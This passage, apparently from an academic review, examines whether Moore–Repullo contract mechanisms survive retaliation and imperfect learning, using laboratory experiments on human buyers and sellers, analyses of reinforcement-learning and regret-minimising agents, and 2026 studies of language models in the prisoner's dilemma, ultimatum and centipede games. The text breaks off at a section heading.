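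The seller may be just as resentful, but retaliation is more expensive for him. He can still avoid his own fine by not challenging, so challenging a buyer who is sure to refuse costs him 425 points and costs her 335. He would have to give up $1.27 to take a dollar from her, and few people in experiments of this kind are willing to do that. Even a seller who cares only about money should challenge only if he thinks she is more than 57 per cent likely to accept. Buyers accepted far less often than that, so most sellers were right not to challenge.

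In general, if *v* is the true value, *c* the counter-offer price, and *F*ᴮ and *F*ˢ the two fines, a fully aggrieved buyer refuses when

ψ > (*v* − *c*) / (*c* + *F*ᴮ + *F*ˢ).

A refusal deprives the seller of the buyer's fine and makes him pay his own, so raising the fines makes revenge cheaper for each dollar the seller loses. With fines of 1,000 points each, the cost would fall from 2 cents per dollar to less than 1. Fehr and colleagues prove that for every mechanism of this form whose price varies with the value, there is some distribution of resentment, the same for buyers and sellers, under which buyers sometimes lie in every equilibrium.

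### Anger or error

Buyers refused 94 per cent of justified counter-offers after small lies about a high-effort good, even though refusing lost them 15 points. Quantal response models allow for mistakes, but they can't explain this rate, because in them a player never chooses the worse of two options more than half the time. Level-k models have the same difficulty, since only a level-0 player would refuse.

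Some direct evidence of resentment also comes from a questionnaire that subjects answered two weeks before the experiment, about how readily they return bad treatment. Buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort, after controlling for their beliefs about challenges. Sellers' scores didn't predict who would challenge, which is consistent with the high cost of retaliation for them.

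The basic model assumes that each side knows how resentful the other is, which makes it hard to explain why sellers challenged any small lies. Fehr and colleagues suggest that resentment is private, and that some buyers who would have accepted the counter-offer lie anyway because sellers can't tell them from the vengeful ones. That would give sellers a reason to challenge occasionally.

To see how much of the problem was confusion, the researchers ran sessions with 80 more subjects and much more thorough training. The instructions explained the other side's incentives, and everyone first played six rounds against a computer that followed the selfish equilibrium. High effort rose to 78 per cent, and small lies after high effort fell to 19 per cent. Sellers challenged 72 per cent of those lies. Pairs still earned an average of 54.5 points, less than the 90 they could have had without any mechanism.

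After the training, buyers refused 23 of 42 counter-offers that followed small lies about a high-effort good, or 55 per cent, down from 94 per cent. This suggests that the training reduced retaliation somewhat, although Fehr and colleagues conclude that it did not. Part of the original refusal rate therefore probably came from misunderstanding, but buyers still refused more than half of these counter-offers after being taught exactly what refusing would cost them.

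### What revenge costs

The two experiments' results differ much less once we account for the cost of revenge. The costs below follow from the rules of each game, and the last column gives the share of justified counter-offers that buyers refused.

| Sessions | Lie | Cost to buyer | Loss to seller | Cost per dollar destroyed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines of 250 | 200–240 for 260 | 15–55 | 705–745 | 2–8 cents | 94% |
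| Fines of 250, extra training | 240 for 260 | 15 | 745 | 2 cents | 15 of 20 |
| Same | 220 for 260 | 35 | 725 | 5 cents | 5 of 10 |
| Same | 200 for 260 | 55 | 705 | 8 cents | 3 of 12 |
| Same | 100–180 for 260 | 75–155 | 605–685 | 11–26 cents | 10 of 26 |
| Fines of 80 | 100 for 260 | 155 | 265 | 58 cents | about 4% |
| Aghion and colleagues, fines of 25 | "low" for 70 | 45 | 75 | 60 cents | under 10% |

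Buyers refused often when revenge was almost free and rarely when it cost more than the top estimate of 46 cents. The pattern is less regular in the middle of the table. Buyers also chose how much to lie, so those who told small lies may already have been more vengeful. Even so, the cost of revenge explains why the same design could provoke widespread retaliation in one laboratory game and very little in another.

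*Giving and Costless Retaliation in the Power-to-Take Game* reports a related result from a simpler game, in which one player can take money from another, who can respond by destroying their own money. The experimenters added options for the taker to give money to the responder and for the responder to destroy the taker's money. Responders then retaliated more severely, but takers took significantly less only when both options were available, so people don't always anticipate retaliation as well as the sellers did.

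Fehr and colleagues tested a smaller fine as a remedy. They set it at 80 points and lowered all prices by 20 points. Sellers now challenged every small lie after high effort, but buyers still refused 9 of the 16 counter-offers that followed.

A new kind of lie also appeared. Forty-one per cent of buyers with a good worth 260 announced 100. They expected a challenge and planned to accept the counter-offer at 105, which guaranteed them 75 points after the fine. Telling the truth would have earned them 90, or lost them 80 if the seller challenged it and they refused the counter-offer. Buyers who feared such a challenge, or who turned down fair gambles in a separate test, were more likely to tell this lie. A smaller fine thus weakens the motive for revenge, but it also lets buyers avoid risk by telling a large lie and giving up only a few points.

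A fine of 80 is already close to the minimum, because at those prices any fine below 65 would let the buyer profit from announcing 100 even if the seller always challenged. Even without fines, revenge would cost the buyer little after the smallest lies. The counter-offer for an announcement of 240 must lie between 240 and 260, so refusing it costs the buyer less than 20 points and the seller more than 240, which means the buyer gives up at most 8 cents for each dollar the seller loses.

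Allowing fewer possible announcements would help more. Suppose the contract allowed only 120 and 260, with the original prices and fines of 80. A buyer who announced 120 for a good worth 260 would face a counter-offer of 125. If she refused it, she would lose 135 points and the seller would lose 285, so she would give up about 0.47 points for each point the seller lost. The Melbourne game had this protection because the good had only two possible values. Real goods can have many, and a contract needs small steps between the allowed announcements if its prices are to reflect small differences in value.

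With lower prices and the fine still at 250, truth-telling earned the buyer 90 points and the seller only 50. In this version, 38 per cent of buyers overstated the value of a high-effort good, apparently because they feared that sellers would resent the unequal split. These overstatements disappeared when the experimenters barred challenges to true announcements, but buyers still retaliated, refusing 87 per cent of justified counter-offers.

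### Fining the seller first

In 2014 the outlook seemed poor. An early version of the paper, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), saw little hope for these mechanisms unless designers could make them proof against retaliation. The published version includes a new mechanism that uses the seller's resentment to counter the buyer's:

1. The buyer and the seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price.
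2. If they disagree, the seller pays a fine at once. He then decides whether to challenge the buyer's announcement. If he doesn't, they trade at the price she announced.
3. If he challenges, the game goes on as before, except that he pays nothing further if she refuses the counter-offer.

The seller's fine used to depend on whether the buyer refused. Now the seller pays it before he decides whether to challenge, so if the buyer then refuses, the seller loses only the sale. If the buyer lied, the lie has also just cost the seller money, which gives him a reason to be angry when the designer wants him to challenge.

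With the earlier prices and fines of 250, a seller who is sure the buyer will refuse would challenge if he were willing to give up 52 cents to take a dollar from the buyer, instead of $1.27. A seller who cares only about money would challenge if he thought the chance of acceptance was above 35 per cent, instead of 57. Revenge still costs the buyer only 3 cents for each dollar the seller loses, so the mechanism relies mainly on making the seller more willing to challenge.

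In the experiment, sellers did become more willing to challenge. With ordinary instructions, they challenged 44 of the 47 understatements that followed high effort, and buyers accepted 33 of those 44 challenges. But the two announcements differed in 46 per cent of all rounds, mostly when the buyer had not understated the value. After low effort, sellers reported the value truthfully in only 64 of 122 cases.

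After the thorough training, the mechanism worked much better. Sellers chose high effort 92 per cent of the time, and when they did, buyers told the truth 94 per cent of the time. In about 85 per cent of all rounds, the seller chose high effort and the announcements matched, so nobody paid a fine. Fehr and colleagues describe truth-telling and efficiency under the new mechanism as high, which fits the trained subjects much better than the untrained ones.

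The redesign also has a theoretical weakness, because simultaneous announcements bring back the problem of matching lies. With the same fines and counter-offers, truth-telling is an equilibrium whenever it was one under the old mechanism, and in some other cases, but new bad equilibria can also appear. If both sides expect an announcement of 240 for a good worth 260, a seller who tells the truth incurs a fine and then faces a buyer who will refuse the counter-offer, so he may prefer to repeat the lie.

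A designer could instead leave players no way to hurt one another. Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer studied rules under which one player's report never changes the other's payoff. Fehr and colleagues apply this condition to a buyer and a seller, where the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays. They show that if the buyer's value and the seller's cost can both vary, neither the price nor the decision to trade can depend on that value or cost. The contract then can't reward one side for an investment that benefits the other, although the mechanism was meant to make such rewards possible.

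### Other motives and other players

Motives besides money can also help the designer. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, studied a mechanism with two equilibria, one that the designer wants and one that is best for the worker. When the rules described a false report as an explicit lie, without changing the payoffs, play shifted towards the truth with little loss of efficiency.

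All these experiments involved people. A program that maximises only its own payoff has ψ = 0 and would accept every profitable counter-offer, so the original mechanism should not fail with it for this reason. This is less certain for an agent built on a language model, because it has learned from text in which people often resent and punish unfair treatment. If this training leaves it with even a slight tendency to retaliate, a mechanism in which revenge costs 2 cents per dollar could fail, while one in which it costs 60 cents would still work with a much stronger tendency.

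The challenger's expectations matter as much as the liar's behaviour. An agent that has learned from human examples to expect retaliation might leave a lie unchallenged even when its opponent would never retaliate. Removing spite from one agent would not restore the threat of a challenge unless the other agent could rely on the change.

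## What agents trained by trial and error learn in staged games

An agent could learn to rely on the seller's challenge through experience instead of reasoning, but only if its training takes it to the points in the game where the challenge matters. Backward induction covers the whole game tree, including branches that nobody would choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts dynamic programming with reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming, which includes backward induction, updates its solution for every state and every action on each pass. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward, updating only its estimate for the state it is in and the action it has just taken.

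Trial-and-error learning saves much computation and works where nobody can write down a full model of the environment. But convergence depends on exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that currently look worse. Rawat warns that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any visible sign.

An agent acting alone isn't harmed by having a poor policy in a state it never visits, but such a policy can do a lot of harm in a Moore–Repullo mechanism, because the buyer's honesty depends on what would happen after a lie. If training succeeds, the buyer stops lying, so the seller gets no more practice at challenging lies and the buyer gets no more practice at responding to challenges.

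### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Learning of this kind can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about the rest of the game "superstitions".

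In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, the buyers who always lied may have held a false belief about how sellers respond to the truth, since they never tested it. But the sellers met many buyers, and the honest ones gave them plenty of practice responding to truthful announcements. If two AI agents train only against each other and the buyer always lies, the seller never gets that practice, so its response to honesty may actually be as bad as the buyer expects.

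### A buyer and a seller who start at random

Suppose two learning programs repeatedly play the mechanism with a good worth 70. Each program records the average payoff it has received from each move at each point in the game. Both play at random for a long time, then always choose the move with the higher average. The figures below are calculated from the contract's payoffs, not taken from experiments.

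While both play at random, the seller challenges half the time and the buyer takes half the counter-offers. Her average payoffs are

truth: ½ × 35 + ¼ × (−30) + ¼ × (−25) = 3.75

lie: ½ × 60 + ¼ × 20 + ¼ × (−25) = 28.75.

The seller also learns an unhelpful habit of challenging truthful "high" announcements. He gains from such a challenge if the buyer wrongly accepts the counter-offer more than 48 per cent of the time. A buyer who plays at random accepts it 50 per cent of the time, so a challenge earns the seller 37.5 points on average, compared with 35 for accepting her announcement.

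| Point in the game | Move | Average after random play | After exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | buyer says "high" | 3.75 | frozen |
| Start | buyer says "low" | 28.75 | falls towards 20 |
| After "high" | seller challenges | 37.5 | frozen |
| After "high" | seller accepts | 35 | frozen |
| After "low" | seller challenges | 12.5 | rises towards 50 |
| After "low" | seller accepts | 10 | frozen |
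| "High", challenged | buyer takes the offer of 75 | −30 | frozen |
| "High", challenged | buyer refuses | −25 | frozen |
| "Low", challenged | buyer takes the offer of 25 | 20 | stays at 20 |
| "Low", challenged | buyer refuses | −25 | frozen |

Once exploration stops, the buyer lies in every round, the seller challenges her, and she takes the counter-offer. She earns 20 points and he earns 50. Her average payoff from lying falls, but it never drops below the 3.75 points recorded for telling the truth.

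Most of the frozen averages are accurate. The error that matters is the seller's average of 37.5 for challenging an honest announcement, which dates from when the buyer played at random. She has since learned to refuse the offer of 75, so the challenge would now lose him 25 points, but he would still make it. If she announced honestly once, she would therefore get −25 and have even less reason to do it again. Only honest announcements could correct the seller's estimate, but his challenges would make them unprofitable for the buyer.

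The result is a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame-perfect, because it depends on the seller's threat to challenge the buyer for being honest, which would hurt the seller if he carried it out. The seller also earns 15 points more in this equilibrium than he would with an honest buyer.

The same programs do better when the good is worth 20. After random play, the buyer has averaged −8.75 for telling the truth and −33.75 for falsely reporting "high", so she tells the truth. The seller challenges her at first, because he averaged 12.5 from challenging "low" and 10 from accepting it. But she now refuses every counter-offer, and he loses 25 points each time. If he challenged "low" 70 times during the random phase, six refusals bring his average below 10 and he stops. He started with the same kind of mistake in both cases, but play keeps returning to the point where he makes it only when the good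 is worth 20.

### Exploration that never stops

Now suppose the buyer keeps saying "high" in one round out of a hundred. If the random phase lasted 400 rounds, she has made about 200 honest announcements and the seller has challenged about 100 of them. Five refusals bring his average payoff from challenging below 35, and he then accepts her honest announcements. She needs more than 230 accepted announcements before her average payoff from honesty passes 20. Because she makes only one every hundred rounds, the whole correction takes roughly 24,000 rounds.

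Programs that give more weight to recent rounds adjust faster. If each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards every new payoff, one refusal is enough to correct the seller, while the buyer needs nine honest announcements in all, which take about 900 rounds. But such a buyer also reacts quickly to mistakes. Three mistaken challenges in a row would lower her estimated payoff from honesty from 35 to below 20, and she would go back to lying.

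Too much exploration also prevents honesty. Suppose that each later move is wrong with probability *e*. The buyer then earns

35 − 60*e* − 5*e*² from the truth and 20 − 5*e* + 45*e*² from a lie.

Telling the truth earns the buyer more than lying only if *e* is below about 23 per cent. The buyer can therefore learn to be honest only after the players have become fairly reliable at the later stages, and only if they are still exploring at that point.

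*Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) proves that this kind of learning succeeds under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a player assigns a number, called a valuation, to each of her moves and normally chooses the move with the highest valuation. She doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs, or even how many players there are.

In the simplest version, the player values each move at whatever she earned the last time she made it. If the game can only be won or lost, a player who can force a win will win every time from some point on. With more than two payoffs, this rule can fail even when she plays alone. In one of Jehiel and Samet's examples, the player may go right and get 2, or go left and then choose between 10 and −10. If she goes left and happens to choose −10, then goes right and gets 2, she will never go left again.

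Occasional exploration alone does not fix this. Jehiel and Samet show that even if the player already knows which of the two later moves is better, she may get 10 only half the time and 2 the other half. Whenever she explores the bad move by accident, she then values going left at that move's payoff and avoids going left until she explores it again.

Combining exploration with average payoffs over all past rounds solves this problem. Jehiel and Samet consider finite games in which players see every earlier move and there is a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. If all players use averages and explore with a fixed probability that is small enough, then with probability 1 there is a time after which they choose the equilibrium move at every point, except when exploring. This includes points off the equilibrium path, which players keep reaching because they explore. The proof starts with the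 shortest games and works up to longer ones, much as backward induction does.

This theorem covers the buyer's game for each value of the good when both sides know the value, so programs that kept exploring would eventually learn to tell the truth, though the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. It also requires every player to learn this way. If only one player does, she is guaranteed only the payoff she could secure whatever the others did. A buyer whose good is worth 70 is guaranteed 20 points, which she already gets by lying.

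Jehiel and Samet acknowledge that keeping a separate valuation for every point is unrealistic in large games. In chess, almost every position after the opening has occurred only once in recorded play. They suggest grouping similar positions so that what is learned at one applies to the rest. Neural networks generalise in a comparable way, so training on frequent positions can also change, and possibly spoil, what an agent does at rare ones. A designer who controls the training can also start some rounds after an honest "high" or a challenged lie, so that the agents practise there even if their own play rarely leads there.

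### Learning to divide a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. By backward induction, the responder accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers as little as possible.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, studied learning in the ultimatum game when small random disturbances never stop. They argue that the payoffs make responders more prone to this noise than proposers, so learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect. Suppose the sum is $10 and the offer is $1. Refusing costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, so proposers have much more reason to learn quickly. They may give up low offers before responders have learned to accept them, which leaves responders with few low offers to learn from. Roth and Erev's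 *Learning in Games* (1995), which applies simple models of adaptation to three two-stage games, allows for the same sequence.

The buyer's mechanism has a similar imbalance. A buyer who wrongly takes the counter-offer after an honest "high" loses only 5 points, so she has little reason to correct the mistake. Until she does, the seller has good reason to challenge honest buyers.

Evolutionary models can also favour backward induction. Hart's *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (2002) analyses populations in which selection spreads successful strategies and mutation occasionally introduces others. It shows that the backward-induction equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when mutation is rare and the populations are large. The proof assumes that the expected number of mutations per generation stays above some positive level. Gorodeisky's *Evolutionary Stability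 for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (2006) removes this assumption.

Population size helps explain the difference from the ultimatum result. If one member in 10,000 mutates, a population of a million has about 100 mutants in each generation. Some of them take branches that everyone else avoids, so selection can still act on how others respond there. Two agents trained against each other have no large population to produce such mutants, so Hart's result is a poor guide to what they will learn.

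Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, trained pairs of simulated players on the ultimatum game with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The proposer could offer a low share, half, or a high share. Without seeing the offer, the responder chose the lowest share it would accept. The players usually swapped roles from round to round, and each state consisted of both players' actions in the previous round. The researchers measured play after 100 million rounds of each run.

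Players that forgot quickly or cared little about future rewards mostly learned the low split that backward induction predicts. Players that had long memories and valued future rewards learned to offer and demand half. For one such setting of memory and patience, fair choices were nearly universal when the low offer was 10 per cent of the sum, and made up about 80 per cent of choices when it was 25 per cent. When it was 45 per cent, fair and low choices were about equally common. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports the same general effect of memory and patience.

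These fair splits may not be failures of backward induction, because the players were in a repeated game. Zheng and colleagues found that a responder who was getting low offers would sometimes demand half, and a few failed deals could lead the proposer to raise later offers. The same could happen in a Moore–Repullo mechanism if a buyer and a seller meet repeatedly. A patient buyer might learn to refuse justified counter-offers because refusals teach the seller to stop challenging her, even if she has no wish to hurt him. Changing partners during training would remove much of this incentive, provided agents cannot recognise one another.

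### What regret minimisation guarantees

Much of the theory of learning in games concerns regret. After *T* rounds, a player's regret is

*R*(*T*) = max over *s* of Σ [*u*(*s*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ is the strategy the player used in round *t*, *o*ₜ is what the others did, *s* is any fixed alternative, and the sum runs over all rounds. It is the amount by which the best fixed strategy would have done better in hindsight. A regret-minimising method shifts play towards actions that would have earned more and ensures that *R*(*T*)/*T* approaches zero.

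If all players learn in this way, their average play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium, as Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) recall in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play that assigns each player an action, and no player gains by switching from the action they are assigned. The coarse version is weaker because it only rules out gains from deciding to switch before learning the assigned action. A game can have many such equilibria, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* that little is known about the properties of the one that learners reach.

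This is a serious gap for mechanism designers. The table lists three patterns of play for a good worth 70, and neither player has regret in any of them.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| tells the truth | accepts "high", would challenge "low" | 35 | 35 |
| lies and takes the counter-offer | challenges "low", would challenge "high" | 20 | 50 |
| lies and would refuse a counter-offer | accepts "low" | 60 | 10 |

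The designer wants only the first. The third is the undetected lie from earlier sections. The buyer doesn't regret her plan to refuse, because the seller never tests it.

The best-known method for staged games, counterfactual regret minimisation, calculates regret separately at each decision point. It can estimate what a player's own untried moves would have earned, which would correct the lying buyer's false belief about honest announcements. However, it weights each point by the chance that the other players' moves lead there, so a point their moves never lead to has no weight.

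In the buyer's game, this can make lying permanent almost at once. Suppose both players start by choosing at random and calculate their regrets exactly. After the first update, the buyer always says "low" and takes the counter-offer, and the seller plans to challenge either announcement. The point after "high" then has zero weight in the seller's updates, so he never revises his plan to challenge there. The buyer knows he would challenge and is right to lie, so play stays in the second row of the table. Versions of the method that sample rounds or start from random regrets may lead to a different outcome.

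Rarely reached branches cause a milder form of the same problem. If the seller challenges a lie once in 1,000 rounds and the buyer wrongly refuses, the buyer loses 45 points in that round, or 0.045 points per round on average. A test of the buyer's average performance would hardly detect this mistake, even though it removes the seller's reason to challenge.

### Learned bidding in a staged auction

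Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026), in *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, measured how closely regret-minimising bidders approach a backward-induction prediction. In these auctions, the price rises each round and bidders choose whether to stay or leave. Staying incurs a fee, such as a blockchain transaction charge, which the seller may promise to reimburse in some rounds. The main experiment had two, three or four bidders. Each privately received a high signal with probability 30 per cent, and the object was worth one unit for each high signal.

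Nelson and colleagues trained the bidders for two million iterations with a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimisation, without ever giving them the predicted strategy. They then calculated how much any one bidder could gain by changing strategy. They counted a strategy profile as a match if every bidder's chance of staying in was within 5 percentage points of the prediction.

| Bidders | Profiles that matched | Largest difference in the chance of staying | Largest possible gain from deviating |
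|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 of 60 | 0.2 points | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 45 of 45 | 0.8 points | 0.00011 |
| 4 | 36 of 45 | 12 points | 0.00025 |

Of the 150 profiles, 141 matched. All nine exceptions came from four-bidder auctions without reimbursement. Even in those, no bidder could have gained more than 0.00025 units on average by deviating, although some chances of staying were off by as much as 12 points. Nelson and colleagues attribute this partly to rounds that bidders seldom reach and partly to bidders who are indifferent between staying and leaving, and so lose nothing by choosing either one too often.

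Results from one of the reimbursement schemes show that the learners could carry value back from later rounds to earlier ones. With two bidders, the seller offers to pay the fee only in the last round in which they can leave. Suppose both have high signals and the fee is 0.1. By backward induction, the promised payment makes both stay in that last round. One round earlier, each stays with probability 0.8. Two rounds earlier, both stay and pay their own fees because of what they can expect later. The seller should earn 0.136 units on average, compared with 0.125 without reimbursement. Averaged over training runs, the seller's gain with the learners was within 1 per cent of the predicted gain at each of the three fees Nelson and colleagues tested.

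The bidders shared one table of regrets, so they could only learn strategies that treated them alike, which made the predicted equilibrium easier to reach. Nelson and colleagues compared the learned strategies with the prediction only at points that the predicted play reaches. They caution that a small average loss can hide a larger error at a rarely reached point, and that their checks do not establish that the learned play is best at every point.

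The auction also gave the learning agents practice in its later rounds, which a Moore–Repullo mechanism would not. In about 9 per cent of two-bidder auctions, both bidders receive high signals and go on to the later rounds, so they keep learning what those rounds are worth through normal play. In the buyer's game, honest play never reaches the later stages.

Work on learned contracts has made subgame perfection an explicit goal. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a procedure for finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium when one agent offers contracts and another responds. In *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025), players arranged in a tree pay those below them to take particular actions. The paper proves that the actions and payments its learners aim for match the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game they play in each round. To reach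 either equilibrium, an agent would still have to learn from experience how the others respond to offers it has stopped making.

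## How language models play sequential games and negotiate

A language model can play a game it has never practised if someone describes the rules in a prompt and asks for a move. Its choices depend on what it learned from human text and from its developer's later training. This makes it harder to predict than the learning programs in the buyer's game, which started from random play and responded only to payoffs.

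### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

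Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts included this number. In round 10, the other player has no later chance to return a favour or punish a defection, so a player who wants points will defect. If both players will defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 gains nothing, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games.

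| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso.

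Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, the last round, which was about as often as in round 9. Like the other large models, it played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Its last-round rate therefore probably reflects how many opponents were still cooperating, and the approaching end seems to have made almost no difference.

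Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of games in both round 8 and round 9, and in none in round 10. Defecting only in the last round takes just the first step of backward induction. A player who also took the second step would defect in round 9 as well.

Stopping after one step can be the best plan, though. One of the fixed programs was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against it, a player who defects from round *k* onward scores 2*k* + 12 points. Defecting only in round 10 scores 32, compared with 30 for defecting from round 9, 14 for defecting from the start and 30 for never defecting. A second step helps against an opponent who cooperates through round 9 and then defects, because defecting from round 9 instead of round 10 raises the total from 28 to 30. But none of the 13 programs in the prisoner's dilemma took the round number into account,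 so the experiment can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have taken a second step when it helped. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that did play against other models, also kept cooperating until the last round, when its cooperation dropped sharply.

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. A model that followed the full chain of reasoning would behave this way, but so would one that treated every round as a separate game, so we can't identify the cause from the outcome alone. Affonso favours the second explanation.

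Cooperation also changed a lot between model generations. It fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso describes the first change as a decline across OpenAI's generations, but both of those models are small, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that a mechanism tested with one model will work the same way with its successor, and all three companies have since released newer models.

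### Offers and refusals

The same experiments included an ultimatum game over 100 tokens, in which backward induction predicts an offer of one token. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the human average of about 40 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. As in the bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, generous offers alone don't show whether the proposer cares about fairness or fears that a low offer would be refused.

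A mechanism with counter-offers depends more on whether a model will give up money to punish someone. Affonso recorded refusals in the ultimatum game but discusses only the offers. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the models rarely cooperated after a defection, but this doesn't show that they would give up money to punish, because defecting also earned more in that round. A buyer who refuses a justified counter-offer does give up money. None of the 38 games includes a challenge followed by a counter-offer, so any conclusion about a Moore–Repullo mechanism from these results is an inference.

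### The centipede game, one move at a time

Affonso also had the models play centipede games with six and ten moves, but combined the results with those from number-guessing games into a score for strategic depth. Saponara and colleagues report each move separately. They asked eight models what they would do at each of six points, telling them each time that both players had passed so far. This shows what a model would do even at points it would not have reached because it would have ended the game earlier.

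The player who takes gets three quarters of the pile, which starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. The first player can take 30 at the first move, the second player 60 at the next, and so on up to 180 at the sixth. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in one version of the game and half the pile in the other. Taking at every move is the backward-induction strategy in both versions.

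At most moves, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took. GPT-5.4 always took from the third move onward. GPT-5.1, released less than six months before GPT-5.4, passed at every move when passing to the end gave both players an equal share. At the last move, it could have taken 180 points but passed for a smaller share, and comparing the two takes no foresight. When passing to the end left both players with nothing, GPT-5.1 became much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

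The researchers turned off the models' reasoning, so each model had to answer without first working through the game in writing. They read the probability of taking from the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of text in its answer. The results therefore describe immediate responses, and the same models might play differently if they could reason first.

### Changing a model's preferences with a prompt

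Saponara and colleagues then tried to make the models play more like people. They used social value orientation, which measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. They took 56 preference profiles from people who had played the same two games, described each profile in a prompt and told the model to act accordingly.

Prompts that described more generous people generally made the models less likely to take. The exception was the last move of the version in which passing left both players with nothing, where the models took more than 80 per cent of the time under any profile. This makes sense because passing would help nobody. On average, the profiles reduced the gap between the models' and people's chances of taking by 36 per cent in the equal-split version and by 25 per cent in the version that could end with nothing. Even so, in the latter, tossing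 a coin at every move would have matched people better than six of the eight models did.

The models' own preferences were less stable. When the researchers measured social value orientation without giving a profile, the answers shifted with the order of the options and the wording of the task. GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when it chose for itself, but generous when it predicted what a participant would choose.

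Whoever writes the prompt can thus change how a model weighs its own payoff against another player's, which could undermine the buyer's mechanism. Suppose a buyer instructs her agent to refuse every counter-offer, and the seller can see the instruction. He would lose 25 points by challenging a lie, so he would let it stand. Backward induction normally rules out such a threat, but an agent that follows its instructions would carry it out. Saponara and colleagues did not test this, and the threat would work only if the seller believed the agent would follow the instruction.

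### Understanding a game and playing it

In the original experiment, people answered questions to check that they understood the rules before playing the centipede game. Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the same test. Five answered correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23 per cent.

Two of the three models that played closest to backward induction therefore failed the test of the rules, while GPT-5.1 passed the test but kept passing the pile to the other player. So taking the pile at every move is poor evidence that a model has worked through the game, just as passing the pile was poor evidence that the chess players couldn't do so. The test covers only the rules, so a model could pass it and still be unable to find the equilibrium.

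Affonso compared three pairs of models that differed in whether they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the scores for the centipede and guessing games in all three pairs, but it changed cooperation much less and did not consistently make the models more selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated somewhat more than its ordinary model, V3.

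Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated how many steps of reasoning 22 models use, based on 13 games in which each model chose once. In some of the games, a leader moved first and a follower responded. The researchers fitted a combination of cognitive hierarchy and quantal response, similar to the one that best described how people played the centipede game in Hu and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most games. Prompting models to reason step by step helped some of the weaker ones but could distract the stronger ones. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

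This method infers depth of reasoning from choices and assumes that a model chooses only to maximize its own payoff in the table. If a model cooperates because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, the method will wrongly count it as a shallow reasoner. A more direct approach would ask the model to solve the game, predict the other player's moves, and then play. Its solution, predictions and play may not agree. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fit the decisions they then made.

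### A proof for games that never end

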